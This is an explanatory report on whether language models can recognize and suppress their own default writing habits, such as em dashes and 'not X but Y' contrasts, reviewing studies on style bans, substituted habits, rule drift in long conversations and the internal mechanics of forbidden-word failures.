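# Can language models recognize their own default writing style when told to suppress it?

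## What are a model's default habits of style, and why might telling it to stop fail?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have a default style that many readers now recognize. They use certain punctuation marks, stock words and sentence patterns even when nobody asks for them. When users tell a model to drop one of these habits, it often becomes rarer without disappearing, or a similar one replaces it. The model may be unable to identify the habit in its own writing, or it may identify the habit but still be unable to avoid it reliably. These explanations call for different remedies, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the models produce text.

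### How a model produces text

A language model works with tokens, short pieces of text that are often whole words and sometimes fragments or punctuation marks. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of two hundred words takes a few hundred rounds. This loop never goes back to change earlier tokens. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026), an essay on the "not X but Y" sentence, contrasts this with a human writer, who drafts, deletes and shows only the clean result. Many current models write working notes before the visible reply, which gives them room to draft, but they also produce these notes token by token.

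Developers build such a model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. They then train it further to act as an assistant, using sample replies, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers, which produces a post-trained model. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, saw this difference when they gave models the first 500 words of existing texts to continue. The base models did so, but the post-trained ones tended to summarize the passage, rate it or answer questions in it until the researchers added an instruction to continue.

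A model receives instructions as text, along with the rest of the conversation. A system prompt is text that a company or app developer places before the conversation. Users normally don't see it, although Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes the ones for its consumer apps (Willison, 2026). Custom instructions are preferences that a user writes once and the app inserts into every conversation. In both cases, an instruction like "avoid em dashes" changes the probabilities of what the model writes next, but doesn't switch anything off.

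Suppose a baker asks a chatbot for a short notice that her shop will now open on Sundays. It replies, "This isn't just a new opening day. It's a new way to start your Sunday—slow, warm and fresh from the oven." She writes back, "Stop doing that. No em dashes, and no 'this isn't X, it's Y'." The chatbot then writes, "Sundays are less about rushing and more about good bread." It has removed the dash and the paired sentences, but it still uses a contrast with something nobody had suggested.

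### What counts as a habit

In this report, a default habit is a feature of style that a model, without being asked, uses more or less often than comparable human writers do in the same genre. Finding a single dash or contrast doesn't establish such a habit, because both are ordinary English.

How often people and models use "not X but Y" depends heavily on genre. Boggia counted it and similar constructions in human texts and in texts from three sizes of Claude. Human speeches had 14.9 per 10,000 words and human encyclopedia articles had 1.2. The models reached 33.5 in speeches, more than double the human rate, but only 1.3 in informal question-and-answer writing, where people reached 8.2. The gap in argumentative essays (22.0 against 17.2) was well within chance. These numbers are uncertain, because the human speeches are mostly a century or more old and neither of the two large gaps would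 remain statistically significant after correcting for seven tests. Still, human use varies so much by genre that a model that never used these constructions would also be writing unlike a person.

The human sample should also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, since an unknown share of later web text comes from models. Pew Research Center sampled 490,000 English-language web pages and found that em dashes rose from 5.79 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.19 in early 2026. Negative parallelism, which includes "not X but Y", rose from 0.87 to 2.36. Using 2026 pages as the human standard would therefore make the models look more normal than they are.

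A model's habits of style exist at several levels, which differ in how hard the habits are to describe and find. Some are a single character or word, like the em dash or "delve", and any search function can list every instance. Others are constructions, which are patterns with slots for different words. The baker's two notices have almost no words in common, yet both contain the same kind of contrast. A plain search can't catch every version of a construction, and one that catches many will also return contrasts that give useful information, such as "the shop is on Mill Lane, not Mill Road".

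The broadest habits concern register, which is the tone, density and rhythm of a whole text. Anthropic's guidance for developers warns of "mannered prose", meaning phrases that show off the writer when a literal phrase was available. "Slow, warm and fresh from the oven" would probably qualify, even though none of its words is a problem by itself. Linguists measure register by counting many grammatical features together. Milička and colleagues used a standard set of 67, which yields scores on six dimensions. They told the post-trained models to keep the manner and style of the original, but most still drifted from the personal, conversational end of the first dimension toward the informational end. The drift is not inevitable, since a few models stayed very close to the source text.

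### The habits of late 2026

The largest recent count is *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), from the digital marketing agency Graphite, which compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 that nine models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers did before ChatGPT, and well-known giveaways such as "delve" 29% less often. But it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just", which tell the reader what a thing isn't, 12 times as often as people. A reader who checked only for dashes would have taken its articles for human writing. Dashes had been a fair clue not long before. McGill University cites a count in which GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, used them 3.28 times as often as human essay writers.

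Habits differ between companies' models. Druck found that Claude Opus 5 makes "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often as people do, while Gemini 3.1 Pro uses intensifiers like "absolutely" 13 times as often. About 65% of the overused patterns belonged to a single model family. Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes a linguist's comparison of two sets of texts on diabetes, in which ChatGPT tended to write more formally than Gemini.

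The habits also change from one version to the next. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports Graphite's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Opus 5. Em dashes fell from 2.92 per 1,000 words to 0.015. "Is genuinely" became 26 times rarer, while "can help you" became eight times more common. Graphite still counted 2,548 overused patterns in Opus 5.5, compared with 2,666 in Opus 5.

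Large totals like those are to be expected, because Graphite checks many candidates and counts any word, short phrase or pattern that a model uses at least twice as often as the human writers, provided it is frequent enough. A ratio can also be large because people hardly ever write the phrase. The firm sells search marketing, and its human sample consists of web articles, so the results may not apply to letters or fiction. Most importantly, every model received one fixed prompt, which did not ask it to sound human or avoid known habits. The counts therefore describe defaults and do not show how much suppression (a fall in the rate of a habit after someone intervenes) an instruction could achieve.

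In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected chats, coding sessions and essays and counted features that psycholinguists associate with slow reading. Compared with human writers, all nine of the newer models they studied used more word pairs that never occur in a reference collection, and more often gave an inanimate subject a verb that normally needs a living one (one model wrote that a conversation was "eating its own tail"). The researchers also translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back to see which features vanished when the meaning stayed roughly fixed. Most did, but machine translation flattens anyone's prose, so the comparison with human text is better evidence, although it uses film subtitles as a rough stand-in for human chat.

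Clark and colleagues and Graphite independently found that Opus 5.5 is closer to human writing than Opus 5. In Clark and colleagues' comparisons of the two models on several measures of difficulty in chat, coding and essays, Opus 5.5 scored lower in 19 of 21. Graphite found that its overall word choice was also closer to that of the human articles, while Astra's was slightly further from it than its predecessor's.

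*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also finds a difference in density, reporting that human scientific prose has more stopwords, small words like "of" and "the", than prose a model has reworked. Alex Reinhart, who led an earlier comparison of human and model text, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* that people change their style with the situation, whereas models "write a certain way" and do not necessarily adjust.

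### Where the habits come from

Much of the evidence suggests that these habits come from the second stage of training. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama model continue the same 9,853 medical abstracts. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, while the post-trained model used it 51.4 times. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human abstracts did.

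The researchers then looked for a cause in human ratings, which developers use to teach models what people prefer. Paid participants compared pairs of abstracts that were about the same length and differed mainly in how many of the suspect words they contained. They picked the abstract with more of those words 52.4% of the time. That preference is far too small for a rater to notice in one sitting, but training can add it up over a vast number of comparisons. The two Llama versions also differ in other ways, so the experiment shows that ratings are a plausible cause but not that they are the main one.

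OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' unintended habit of filling metaphors with goblins and gremlins back to the training of a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The reward for playful language scored replies with these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Mentions of the creatures also rose by nearly the same proportion in test replies without the Nerdy prompt. It took staff months to find the source, and by then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI told it to stop instead. The system prompt of its coding app, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request.

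Training on checkable tasks may instead push models toward compression. Clark and colleagues trained a small model to turn event records into sentences and reduced its reward for longer outputs. Each event had a longer and a shorter correct wording, for instance with and without an optional "that". Without a constraint keeping the model close to its starting point, any length penalty led it to drop "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it was trained on, whereas people keep or drop it depending on context. The preference spread to uses of "that" not covered in training, but to only one of four unrelated constructions. The result shows that a length penalty can make a model's writing more compressed, but not that this is how large companies' models became dense.

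Explanations for the two best-known habits are more speculative. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) treats the em dash as a remnant of Markdown, the simple markup for headings and lists that is common in the training data, because the dash is the only structural mark still available when a model has to write plain prose. Its rate ranges from zero in Llama models to nearly seven per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1, which suggests that later training determines how much of the tendency survives. Boggia attributes "not X but Y" to promotional writing on the web and to raters who like a confident tone, but acknowledges that both explanations are inferences.

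### Five steps to obeying "stop doing that"

Companies now publish instructions for suppressing these habits. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, warns that Astra may repeat phrases across sessions and supplies a prompt that bans "delve", "genuinely", "This isn't about X. It's about Y." and several others. A person would need five things to follow such a list, and the same five are useful for sorting a model's failures.

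1. Understand the description. The baker's "that" might mean the dash, the contrast or the whole sugary tone, and "this isn't X, it's Y" might mean those exact words or any sentence that works the same way.
2. Know that the habit is one's own. The model would need some information that it, in particular, tends to write this way.
3. Spot the habit in a text. Given a stranger's notice about Sunday opening, the model would have to pick out the sentence with the contrast.
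4. Spot it in one's own draft, either while writing "This isn't just a new opening day" or on looking back at it.
5. Write something else, such as "From this week we are open on Sundays from eight."

According to the recognition account, an instruction to stop a habit fails at steps two to four because the model cannot identify the habit in its own output. According to the control account, the model can complete those steps but fails at step five. A failure at step one supports neither account, because a clearer instruction would fix it.

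The way these habits arose makes the recognition account somewhat plausible. Training made certain words and patterns more likely without giving the model a description of them, and OpenAI's own staff needed an investigation to find the goblin habit. A model's training data includes a lot of writing about how chatbots write, but most of it concerns older chatbots. The web is full of complaints about em dashes, which Astra hardly uses, and Druck found that Astra and the model before it share only 45% of the overused patterns found in either. A model that relied on this material would often describe the habits of earlier models instead of its own. This evidence is circumstantial, though, and a model might have some other access to its own tendencies.

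A model may fail to control its style because it generates text one token at a time. Once it has written "This isn't just a new opening day.", the next sentence will most likely begin with "It's", so recognizing the pattern at that point comes a sentence too late. Small chances also add up. Suppose an instruction cuts the probability of the contrast to 2% in each sentence, independently of the others. In a text of 50 sentences, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If one appeared, the baker would say that the model had ignored her, even though the instruction had prevented most of the contrasts.

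A model may not need every step on the list. It can easily follow a ban on em dashes without knowing that it overuses them, so step two matters mainly for loose requests like "write less like an AI". Steps three and four may be unnecessary too, if the instruction directly lowers the probability of a dash and the model never does anything like searching its draft. Successful suppression is therefore weak evidence that a model has recognized anything.

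Habits that the instruction doesn't name are more revealing. The baker named two, the dash and "this isn't X, it's Y". She didn't name "less X and more Y", a similar habit, and the model used it. Substitution occurs when such unnamed habits become more frequent as a named one becomes less frequent. It could happen because the model didn't recognize the new sentence as another case of the old habit, or because it did but had nothing more probable to write. The second notice doesn't show which explanation is right. She could learn more by pasting it back with the contrast underlined and asking for a plain replacement, since the underlining spares the model steps two to four. If the model returns a plain sentence, it probably failed to recognize the habit the first time. Another contrast would support the second explanation, a failure of control.

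## What happens when a model is told to drop a habit?

The baker named two habits exactly but didn't mention a third. Other users forbid one punctuation mark, list dozens of phrases to avoid, or just ask a chatbot to sound less like a machine. Precise instructions tend to work better than vague ones, but the choice of model can matter even more. Some models have used a punctuation mark even after being told not to.

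### The em dash

Through much of 2025, ChatGPT often used em dashes after users told it not to, though the ban should be easy to obey because it names an exact character. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, one user reported that ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed it had understood and saved the preference, then used dashes throughout the same conversation. Another recommended a prompt about a harsh professor who gives a zero for any em dash. A third selected a single sentence and asked ChatGPT to remove or replace its dash, but the new version still had one.

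That last complaint resembles the test suggested for the baker. The user had already found the dash, so the model only had to write a sentence without one. If the user's report is accurate, this was a failure of control. The confirmations are less informative, because a model is likely to reply "understood" to any such request, whatever it writes afterwards.

In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when users tell it in their custom instructions not to use em dashes. It had previously ignored that instruction, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.1, which it promoted as better at following instructions. ChatGPT's default did not change, and in a post quoted in heise online's *Sam Altman*, OpenAI said more modestly that ChatGPT was now "better at not using em dashes"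 for users who gave it this custom instruction.

Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that some users replied to Altman with examples of ChatGPT using em dashes after being told not to. OpenAI also had ChatGPT write an apology for "ruining the em dash", and the apology contained one. The apology is poor evidence, since Gizmodo doesn't mention whether ChatGPT had been told to avoid em dashes when it wrote it.

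*The Last Fingerprint* provides the counts that these anecdotes lack. Four models wrote essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics under three prompts. The first prompt only requested the essay, the second also banned Markdown formatting, and the third added "Do not use em dashes."

| Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
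| Markdown banned | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Markdown and em dashes banned | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The explicit ban removed two-thirds of GPT-4.1's dashes, but the model still used more than the average for eight published human essays, which was 3.23 per 1,000 words (the essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12). It did worse when the prompt asked for 5,000 words, using 6.97 dashes per 1,000 words despite the ban. Claude Opus 4.6 used none at either length. An unclear instruction is unlikely to explain GPT-4.1's failure. The experiment didn't test whether the model could identify its own dashes.

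When the prompt banned only Markdown and didn't mention em dashes, Opus 4.6 still dropped them almost completely. A larger comparison of twelve models used a similar instruction, which eliminated or nearly eliminated Markdown from all of them. Em dashes fell by 98% in Opus 4.6, 22% in DeepSeek V3 and 14% in GPT-4.1. So at least some models can drop a habit that the prompt doesn't name. Opus 4.6 may treat the dash as a kind of formatting, or a ban on formatting may move it into a plainer register where dashes are rare. The samples are small, with about ten essays per model and prompt, and GPT-4.1's em dash rate under the Markdown ban was 9.10 in one comparison and 8.20 in the other. Small differences therefore mean little, but the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 is far too large to dismiss as sampling variation.

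### A list of forbidden expressions

Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, describe an attempt to suppress a whole manner of writing, rather than a single text character, by listing examples of it. They built Lita, an AI companion that remembers its users and sometimes starts conversations, and ran it for about a month in the Slack workspace of nine colleagues. Lita used Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and wrote in Japanese. Its prompt described a casual child of late primary-school age who replies in one or two sentences.

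An early version of the prompt included the line "do not become poem-like". Ikeda kept seeing poetic replies during the pilot, so he expanded that line into a list of banned expressions with worked examples, and revised it again three days later. The final prompt listed nine expressions.

Lita also wrote first-person notes about what it had "noticed" about itself, and the prompt for these notes didn't contain the ban. Ikeda and Ishikawa could therefore compare the same model's writing with and without the ban. They counted the forbidden expressions and also sensory vocabulary, which wasn't on the banned list.

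| Text | Share with a forbidden expression | Share with sensory vocabulary | Sensory vocabulary per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lita's replies (ban) | 1.1% | 15.6% | 5.35 |
| Messages Lita started (ban) | 0.9% | 21.7% | 5.46 |
| Lita's notes (no ban) | 17.4% | 47.3% | 10.62 |
| Participants' messages | 0.0% | 4.3% | 2.50 |

The forbidden expressions almost disappeared where the ban applied, but Lita still used sensory words about twice as often as the participants did, after adjusting for length. Words for sounds were especially common, appearing in 18.2% of the messages Lita started, compared with 3.5% of the participants' own. One participant noticed "a strong fixation on sound".

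Naming a feature in the prompt didn't always suppress it either. The prompt also forbade ellipses, but 13.0% of Lita's replies contained one. An ellipsis is at least as easy to spot as a word, so it seems unlikely that Lita used them because it failed to recognize them. The same is true of GPT-4.1's dashes.

Lita was a working system and its makers ran no randomized test, so the difference between the notes and the replies may have other causes. The notes were private reflections, which would probably be more poetic than chat even if the same ban covered both. The prompt for the notes also gave two stock openings as examples, and 99.5% of the 184 notes began with one of them. Ikeda and Ishikawa first took this uniformity as a sign of the model's own underlying style, but withdrew that interpretation when they saw the examples in the prompt.

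The model may also have picked up sensory words from its prompts, since every prompt for a message included eight of Lita's notes, nearly half of which contained such words. The researchers chose the sensory categories after a participant had criticized Lita's style, so they were looking for an excess that somebody had already noticed. Because the audit covered one model and one language, it is best read as a well-documented case in which a list suppressed most of its entries but left a related habit noticeable.

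### A ban on "not X but Y"

Boggia tested a ban on the "not X but Y" construction using 72 Italian texts. Three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) wrote speeches, promotional texts and argumentative essays on four topics each, once with a neutral prompt and once with an added instruction. The instruction was to write affirmatively and avoid negating one thing to replace it with something grander, and it included three Italian patterns as examples.

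In speeches, the construction and its close variants fell 72%, from 39.6 to 10.9 per 10,000 words. In essays, they fell 70%, from 56.9 to 17.2. In promotional texts, they fell from 32.3 to 16.8, but with only twelve texts in each group, that drop could easily be due to chance.

The models behind these averages differed widely. Sonnet and Opus stopped using the construction altogether, while Haiku, the smallest, only about halved its rate. Boggia writes that the instruction brought the models back to roughly the human level, which he puts at about 12 in Italian essays and 14 in speeches. But if two of the three models wrote none, Haiku must have stayed well above that level. The human rates are also rough, since the essay rate comes from a single eighteenth-century author, Cesare Beccaria.

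Sonnet and Opus obeyed a ban on a loosely defined construction more completely than GPT-4.1 obeyed a ban on one character. This makes it hard to predict how well a model will obey a ban based only on how precise the ban is. The Claude models may have been better at following instructions in general, and the examples in Boggia's prompt probably helped.

Boggia also tried changing a model directly, by training an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. An adapter is a small set of additional weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which developers attach to a model without changing its original weights. The training used 797 pairs of passages with similar content, one containing the construction and the other plain, and the adapter learned to imitate the plain ones. Across speeches, promotional texts and essays, the construction's rate fell by about 98%, from 75.4 to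 1.7 per 10,000 words.

The adapter's strength can be adjusted. In a second run, the rate in essays was 12.3 at three-quarters strength, close to the human figure. The rate in promotional texts rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at one-quarter strength, then fell at higher settings. This run used only six prompts with six texts each, and Boggia checked informally, but did not measure, whether the adapter's texts kept their sense.

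The adapter shows that even a small model could produce plain wording. Training had changed the probabilities directly, so the model didn't have to identify anything, and the result leaves open whether an instruction could have produced the same wording.

An earlier adapter is more relevant to the two accounts. Boggia trained it on 570 pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that makes the preferred text in each pair more probable relative to the other. The model learned to favor the plain passages in its training pairs, yet its rate in new texts rose from 60.3 to 68.9. Favoring a plain sentence over an emphatic one is evidently easier than writing a plain one unaided, as the control account predicts. But the evidence is weak, because the model might have memorized those pairs, and assigning a higher probability to a passage is very different from identifying a habit in it.

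### "Write less like an AI"

Few studies directly test requests like "do not sound like an AI", and most of the evidence comes from related instructions about register. One is the early line in Lita's prompt, but Ikeda and Ishikawa give no counts for the days when it was used alone. Milička and colleagues told post-trained models to keep the style of a text they were continuing, and most of them still drifted toward informational prose.

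Models also tend to remove traces of regional English from people's writing. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) reports that an instruction to preserve such features reduced the average erasure score by 29%, from 0.116 to 0.082. A neutral prompt had already reduced it by 19%, so only part of the improvement came from the request to preserve them. Before any such request, the models erased pragmatic markers, which signal a speaker's attitude or manage a conversation, about twice as often as distinctive vocabulary. If an instruction only asks for preservation, the model must determine which of these features matter.

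A vague instruction can also push a model too far. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares students' messages with messages from current models told to sound like a private group chat. The models moved so far from the stiff, noun-heavy style that people associate with chatbots that they relied more on verbs than the students did. They also used a more varied vocabulary than the students.

When the researchers asked models to judge which messages came from an AI, most post-trained models looked for that same stiff style, which led them toward the wrong answer in this collection. The paper suggests an outdated stereotype of AI writing as one explanation, but its data can't test this. A model with such a stereotype would struggle to "write less like an AI" even with perfect control over its style, because it would avoid habits it no longer had. The recognition account has an advantage here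 because following a loose request requires a model to know its own habits (step two), whereas following a ban on em dashes does not.

### What replaces a suppressed habit?

A model has substituted one habit for another only if it uses the second more often after the first is banned, and none of these tests measured such an increase. If the baker's chatbot used "less X and more Y" just as often before her ban, it was only continuing an old habit. Boggia counted one family of constructions, so a speech that replaced "This is not a shop, it is a home" with "This is less a shop than a home" would have counted as compliant. *The Last Fingerprint* doesn't compare rates of the colons, commas or parentheses that might have replaced the missing dashes. Ikeda and Ishikawa report no rate of sensory vocabulary for Lita's replies before the ban, so readers can't tell whether it changed.

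A model told to stop using em dashes has to replace them with something, such as a comma or a full stop. This becomes a problem when the model also overuses the replacement. Graphite compared two Claude versions and found a similar pattern. In one version, em dashes were nearly gone and "can help you" was eight times as common as in the other. But neither version was told to drop a habit, and the two changes may be unrelated.

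*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested the suppression of subject matter instead of style, using prompts that told models to avoid concepts such as "knife" or "password". The models never used the words for the forbidden concept, but their text was slightly closer in meaning to it than text from prompts that hadn't mentioned it. The difference was 0.012 on the similarity measure (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.022), and the instruction may have caused it by mentioning the concept. In other experiments, such as those in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), models sometimes used the forbidden word itself.

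### Long conversations

An instruction that works in the first reply may have less effect by the fiftieth. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations of 50 user turns with eleven models, using rules about style, language, format and length that people had given chatbots in real conversations. They discarded any rule that models usually followed without being told, so every remaining rule required models to depart from their default behavior.

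When a model received one rule at the start, the share of replies that followed it fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. The drop was 38% with three rules at the start, and 63% when the researchers added the rules one at a time. Replacing the old rule with a new one restored compliance to its original level, but it then often declined faster than before. The models could evidently still follow a rule late in a conversation if they had received it recently.

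Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the eleven, lost no more than 12% with a single rule. The other ten were open-weight models, and the strongest current systems may drift less. Another language model judged whether each reply obeyed, and it was right in about 94% of test cases. The problem extends to speech. *Style Amnesia* (2025) found that models that talk aloud couldn't keep even one requested speaking style consistent from turn to turn.

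Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, found models breaking rules that they could still repeat, which suggests that forgetting was not the cause. Seven models received research briefs with five to eight firm constraints and developed a proposal over six turns, while a simulated user kept asking for more novelty or another component. After each of the first five turns, the model had to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation. Every final restatement that fitted within the output limit was at least 80% accurate.

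The proposals still departed from the constraints. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, GPT-5.4 stretched or broke at least one constraint in 7.9% of its runs, and Llama-3.3-70B did so in 93.4%. With GPT-5.4 as a stricter judge, the rates ranged from 42.1% to 98.7% across models. Most of the cases Opus flagged stretched a constraint without breaking it. Human raters found outright violations in 36.6% of the runs with a demanding user, compared with 7.7% when the model wrote a single proposal with no follow-up.

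The experiment makes forgetting an unlikely explanation for this pattern, but it leaves open whether the failure is one of recognition or control. Kruthof's name for the pattern, "knows-but-violates", suggests control. However, the brief was still in the conversation, and a model can copy out a budget limit without detecting that its own plan exceeds it. Restating a rule belongs to step one on the earlier list, understanding the description, while finding a violation in one's own draft is step four. ChatGPT's promises to avoid the em dash leave the same question open.

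### Does the model just obey the list?

Lita's replies dropped most of the listed expressions but kept much of the sensory vocabulary. The model may have failed to recognize the remaining words as part of the same habit, as the recognition account holds, or it may have recognized them and kept using them because they weren't among the nine expressions listed in the prompt. For example, if the baker bans only "delve", a model that writes "explore" instead has followed her instruction.

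Lita's prompt makes the case harder to judge because it prohibited poetic expression in general as well as naming examples. Lita's notes described things like a washing machine and the thickness of soba broth. Such descriptions may well contain sensory words without being poetic, so a model could keep those words and reasonably be following the whole instruction. The model could also have classed the words as poetic and failed to write without them, which is the explanation given by the control account.

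However, literal obedience can't fully explain every model's behavior. When the prompt banned only Markdown, Claude Opus 4.6 also dropped nearly all of its em dashes, which a model following the instruction literally would have kept. GPT-4.1 kept most of its em dashes under the same instruction, but it also kept many when the prompt banned them by name, so literal obedience may not explain its behavior in the first case either.

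The baker could narrow down the possibilities by adding to her request, "These are only examples, so drop anything that works the same way." If the chatbot then stopped using "less X and more Y", it had probably been taking her list literally. If it kept using the phrase, a literal reading would no longer explain why, and the underlining test described earlier would help show whether the chatbot failed to recognize the pattern or recognized it but failed to avoid it.

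## Why does a model sometimes produce exactly what it was told to avoid?

The baker's chatbot may not have recognized that "less X and more Y" belonged to the habit she had banned. A model in Kruthof's experiment could restate a budget limit without detecting that its plan exceeded it. Such misunderstandings are much less likely when the ban names a single word, as when a user writes "Do not use the word Paris" and the model answers "Paris". Failures of this kind are the strongest evidence for the control account, and small models produce them often enough for researchers to study them closely.

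### Pull and push

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the independent researcher Shailesh Rana measured two opposing influences on a model's answer. The pull is the probability that the model gives a certain word when it isn't banned. The push is how much the ban lowers that probability. After first publishing the work in January 2026, Rana found errors, reran every experiment and replaced the original figures.

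The test used 2,500 fill-in-the-blank prompts, each with one obvious answer. They included idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts, everyday knowledge and some surreal sentences. A prompt qualified only if a separate model chose the intended word without having seen it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, then answered each prompt in one word, both with and without an instruction to avoid the obvious answer.

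Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its probabilities directly. To calculate the pull, P₀, Rana added up the probabilities of the ways to write the word, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", and excluded longer words such as "Parisian". The same calculation with the ban gives P₁, and the push is P₀ − P₁. If a ban lowers "Paris" from 0.95 to 0.30, the pull is 0.95 and the push is 0.65. A negative push means the ban made the word more likely.

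Rana also drew 16 answers to every prompt with a ban, or 40,000 in total, and counted how many contained the forbidden word.

| Pull (P₀) | Prompts | Answers containing the word despite the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 43.9% |

The ban had an effect. Without it, the model would have given the word at least 80% of the time in the last row. But the stronger the pull toward the word, the more often the model gave it anyway. The pull predicts these averages well but individual prompts poorly, since the model never gave the word on some prompts with a strong pull and nearly always gave it on others.

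### How a strong default survives a working instruction

Before a model assigns probabilities, it calculates a raw score for every possible token. As a simplification, a ban lowers the forbidden word's score by a fixed amount, which divides the word's odds by a fixed number (say, 50).

If "Paris" has a probability of 98% without the ban, its odds are 49 to 1. The ban divides those odds by 50, leaving 0.98 to 1, so the model still answers "Paris" about 49% of the time. A word with a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. The same ban reduces them to 1 to 450, and the word appears about 0.2% of the time.

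The push varies between prompts. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most probable answer under the ban contained the forbidden word, which happened with 624 of the 2,500 prompts. Among prompts with a pull of 0.8 or more, the average push was 0.90 in the successes and 0.19 in the failures. Part of that gap follows from the definition of failure, because a word can't remain the top answer unless its probability stays high. Even so, the same instruction had very different effects on prompts with about the same pull.

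### The last few layers

A model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer adds to a running internal state, and the model calculates its probabilities for the next token from the state after the last layer. Rana used a technique called the logit lens to convert the state after each of Qwen's 28 layers into probabilities, as if the model had stopped there.

The forbidden word's probability stayed near zero for the first 22 layers and then rose. On prompts that strongly favored the word, the probability peaked shortly before the last layer and fell to 0.22 when the model obeyed the ban. When the model disobeyed, the probability kept rising to 0.86, compared with 0.94 without the ban.

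Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from elsewhere in the text, and a feed-forward component, which processes the information at the current position. In the last layer, attention lowered the forbidden word's score by 1.2 in the successes and 0.8 in the failures. The feed-forward component raised it by 9.7 in the successes and 12.4 in the failures, so it accounted for more of the difference between the two groups.

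Rana then reran 250 prompts with the ban, but replaced the state at the answer position in one layer with the state from the run without the ban. Replacements in the first 18 layers changed almost nothing. Later ones raised the banned word's probability where the ban had worked and lowered it where the ban had failed. The small effect in early layers is the more informative result, because the model calculates its output from the last layer's state, so a replacement there has to change the answer. The experiment shows where the ban takes effect, but not why it works for one prompt and fails for another.

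These measurements fit the control account well. In many failures, the ban lowered the word's probability, but not enough to change the answer. Rana didn't ask the model whether its answers broke the rule, so the experiment doesn't test recognition directly. However, comparing a one-word answer with a word quoted in the prompt is about the easiest recognition task possible.

A more serious objection is that the prompts contain conflicting demands. No other single word correctly completes "The capital of France is ___", so the model has to break the rule or give a worse answer. It may be able to avoid the word but still produce it because it prioritizes the correct answer.

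In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models pairs of conflicting rules. The models always broke a ban on a letter when another rule required a word containing it, but they usually kept a ban on digits when another rule required numbers written as digits. Models evidently put a competing request ahead of some bans but not others, so it is hard to know which of Rana's failures happened for that reason.

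### Naming a word can make it more likely

In 27.2% of Rana's failures and 12.8% of the successes, the ban made the forbidden word more probable. This was the typical failure when the pull was weak. In the 62 failures with a pull below 0.2, the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. In the other 942 prompts with a weak pull, it lowered the probability by an average of only 0.02. Across all the weak-pull prompts, the ban had almost no net effect.

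A model told to avoid a word sometimes uses it anyway, probably because the instruction has to mention the word. In ordinary text, a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, and a model trained to predict text learns this. "Do not use the word 'nails'" therefore discourages the model from using "nails", but also makes the word more likely by mentioning it. The mention can't add much when the question already points strongly to "nails", but otherwise it may be the strongest hint in the prompt.

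Greater attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" can't explain why a model produces that word. Rana found this pattern in 89.6% of failures, but also in 92.6% of successes.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of placing other text between the ban and the model's reply. The title refers to psychological research suggesting that trying to suppress a thought can make it more accessible. They built 5,000 prompts from templates, such as a request to write about farm animals without mentioning sheep, and followed the ban with up to 1,024 tokens of related text, grammatical filler or repetition. They then measured the forbidden word's probability in nine open-weight models, ranging from GPT-2 Small to gpt-oss-20b.

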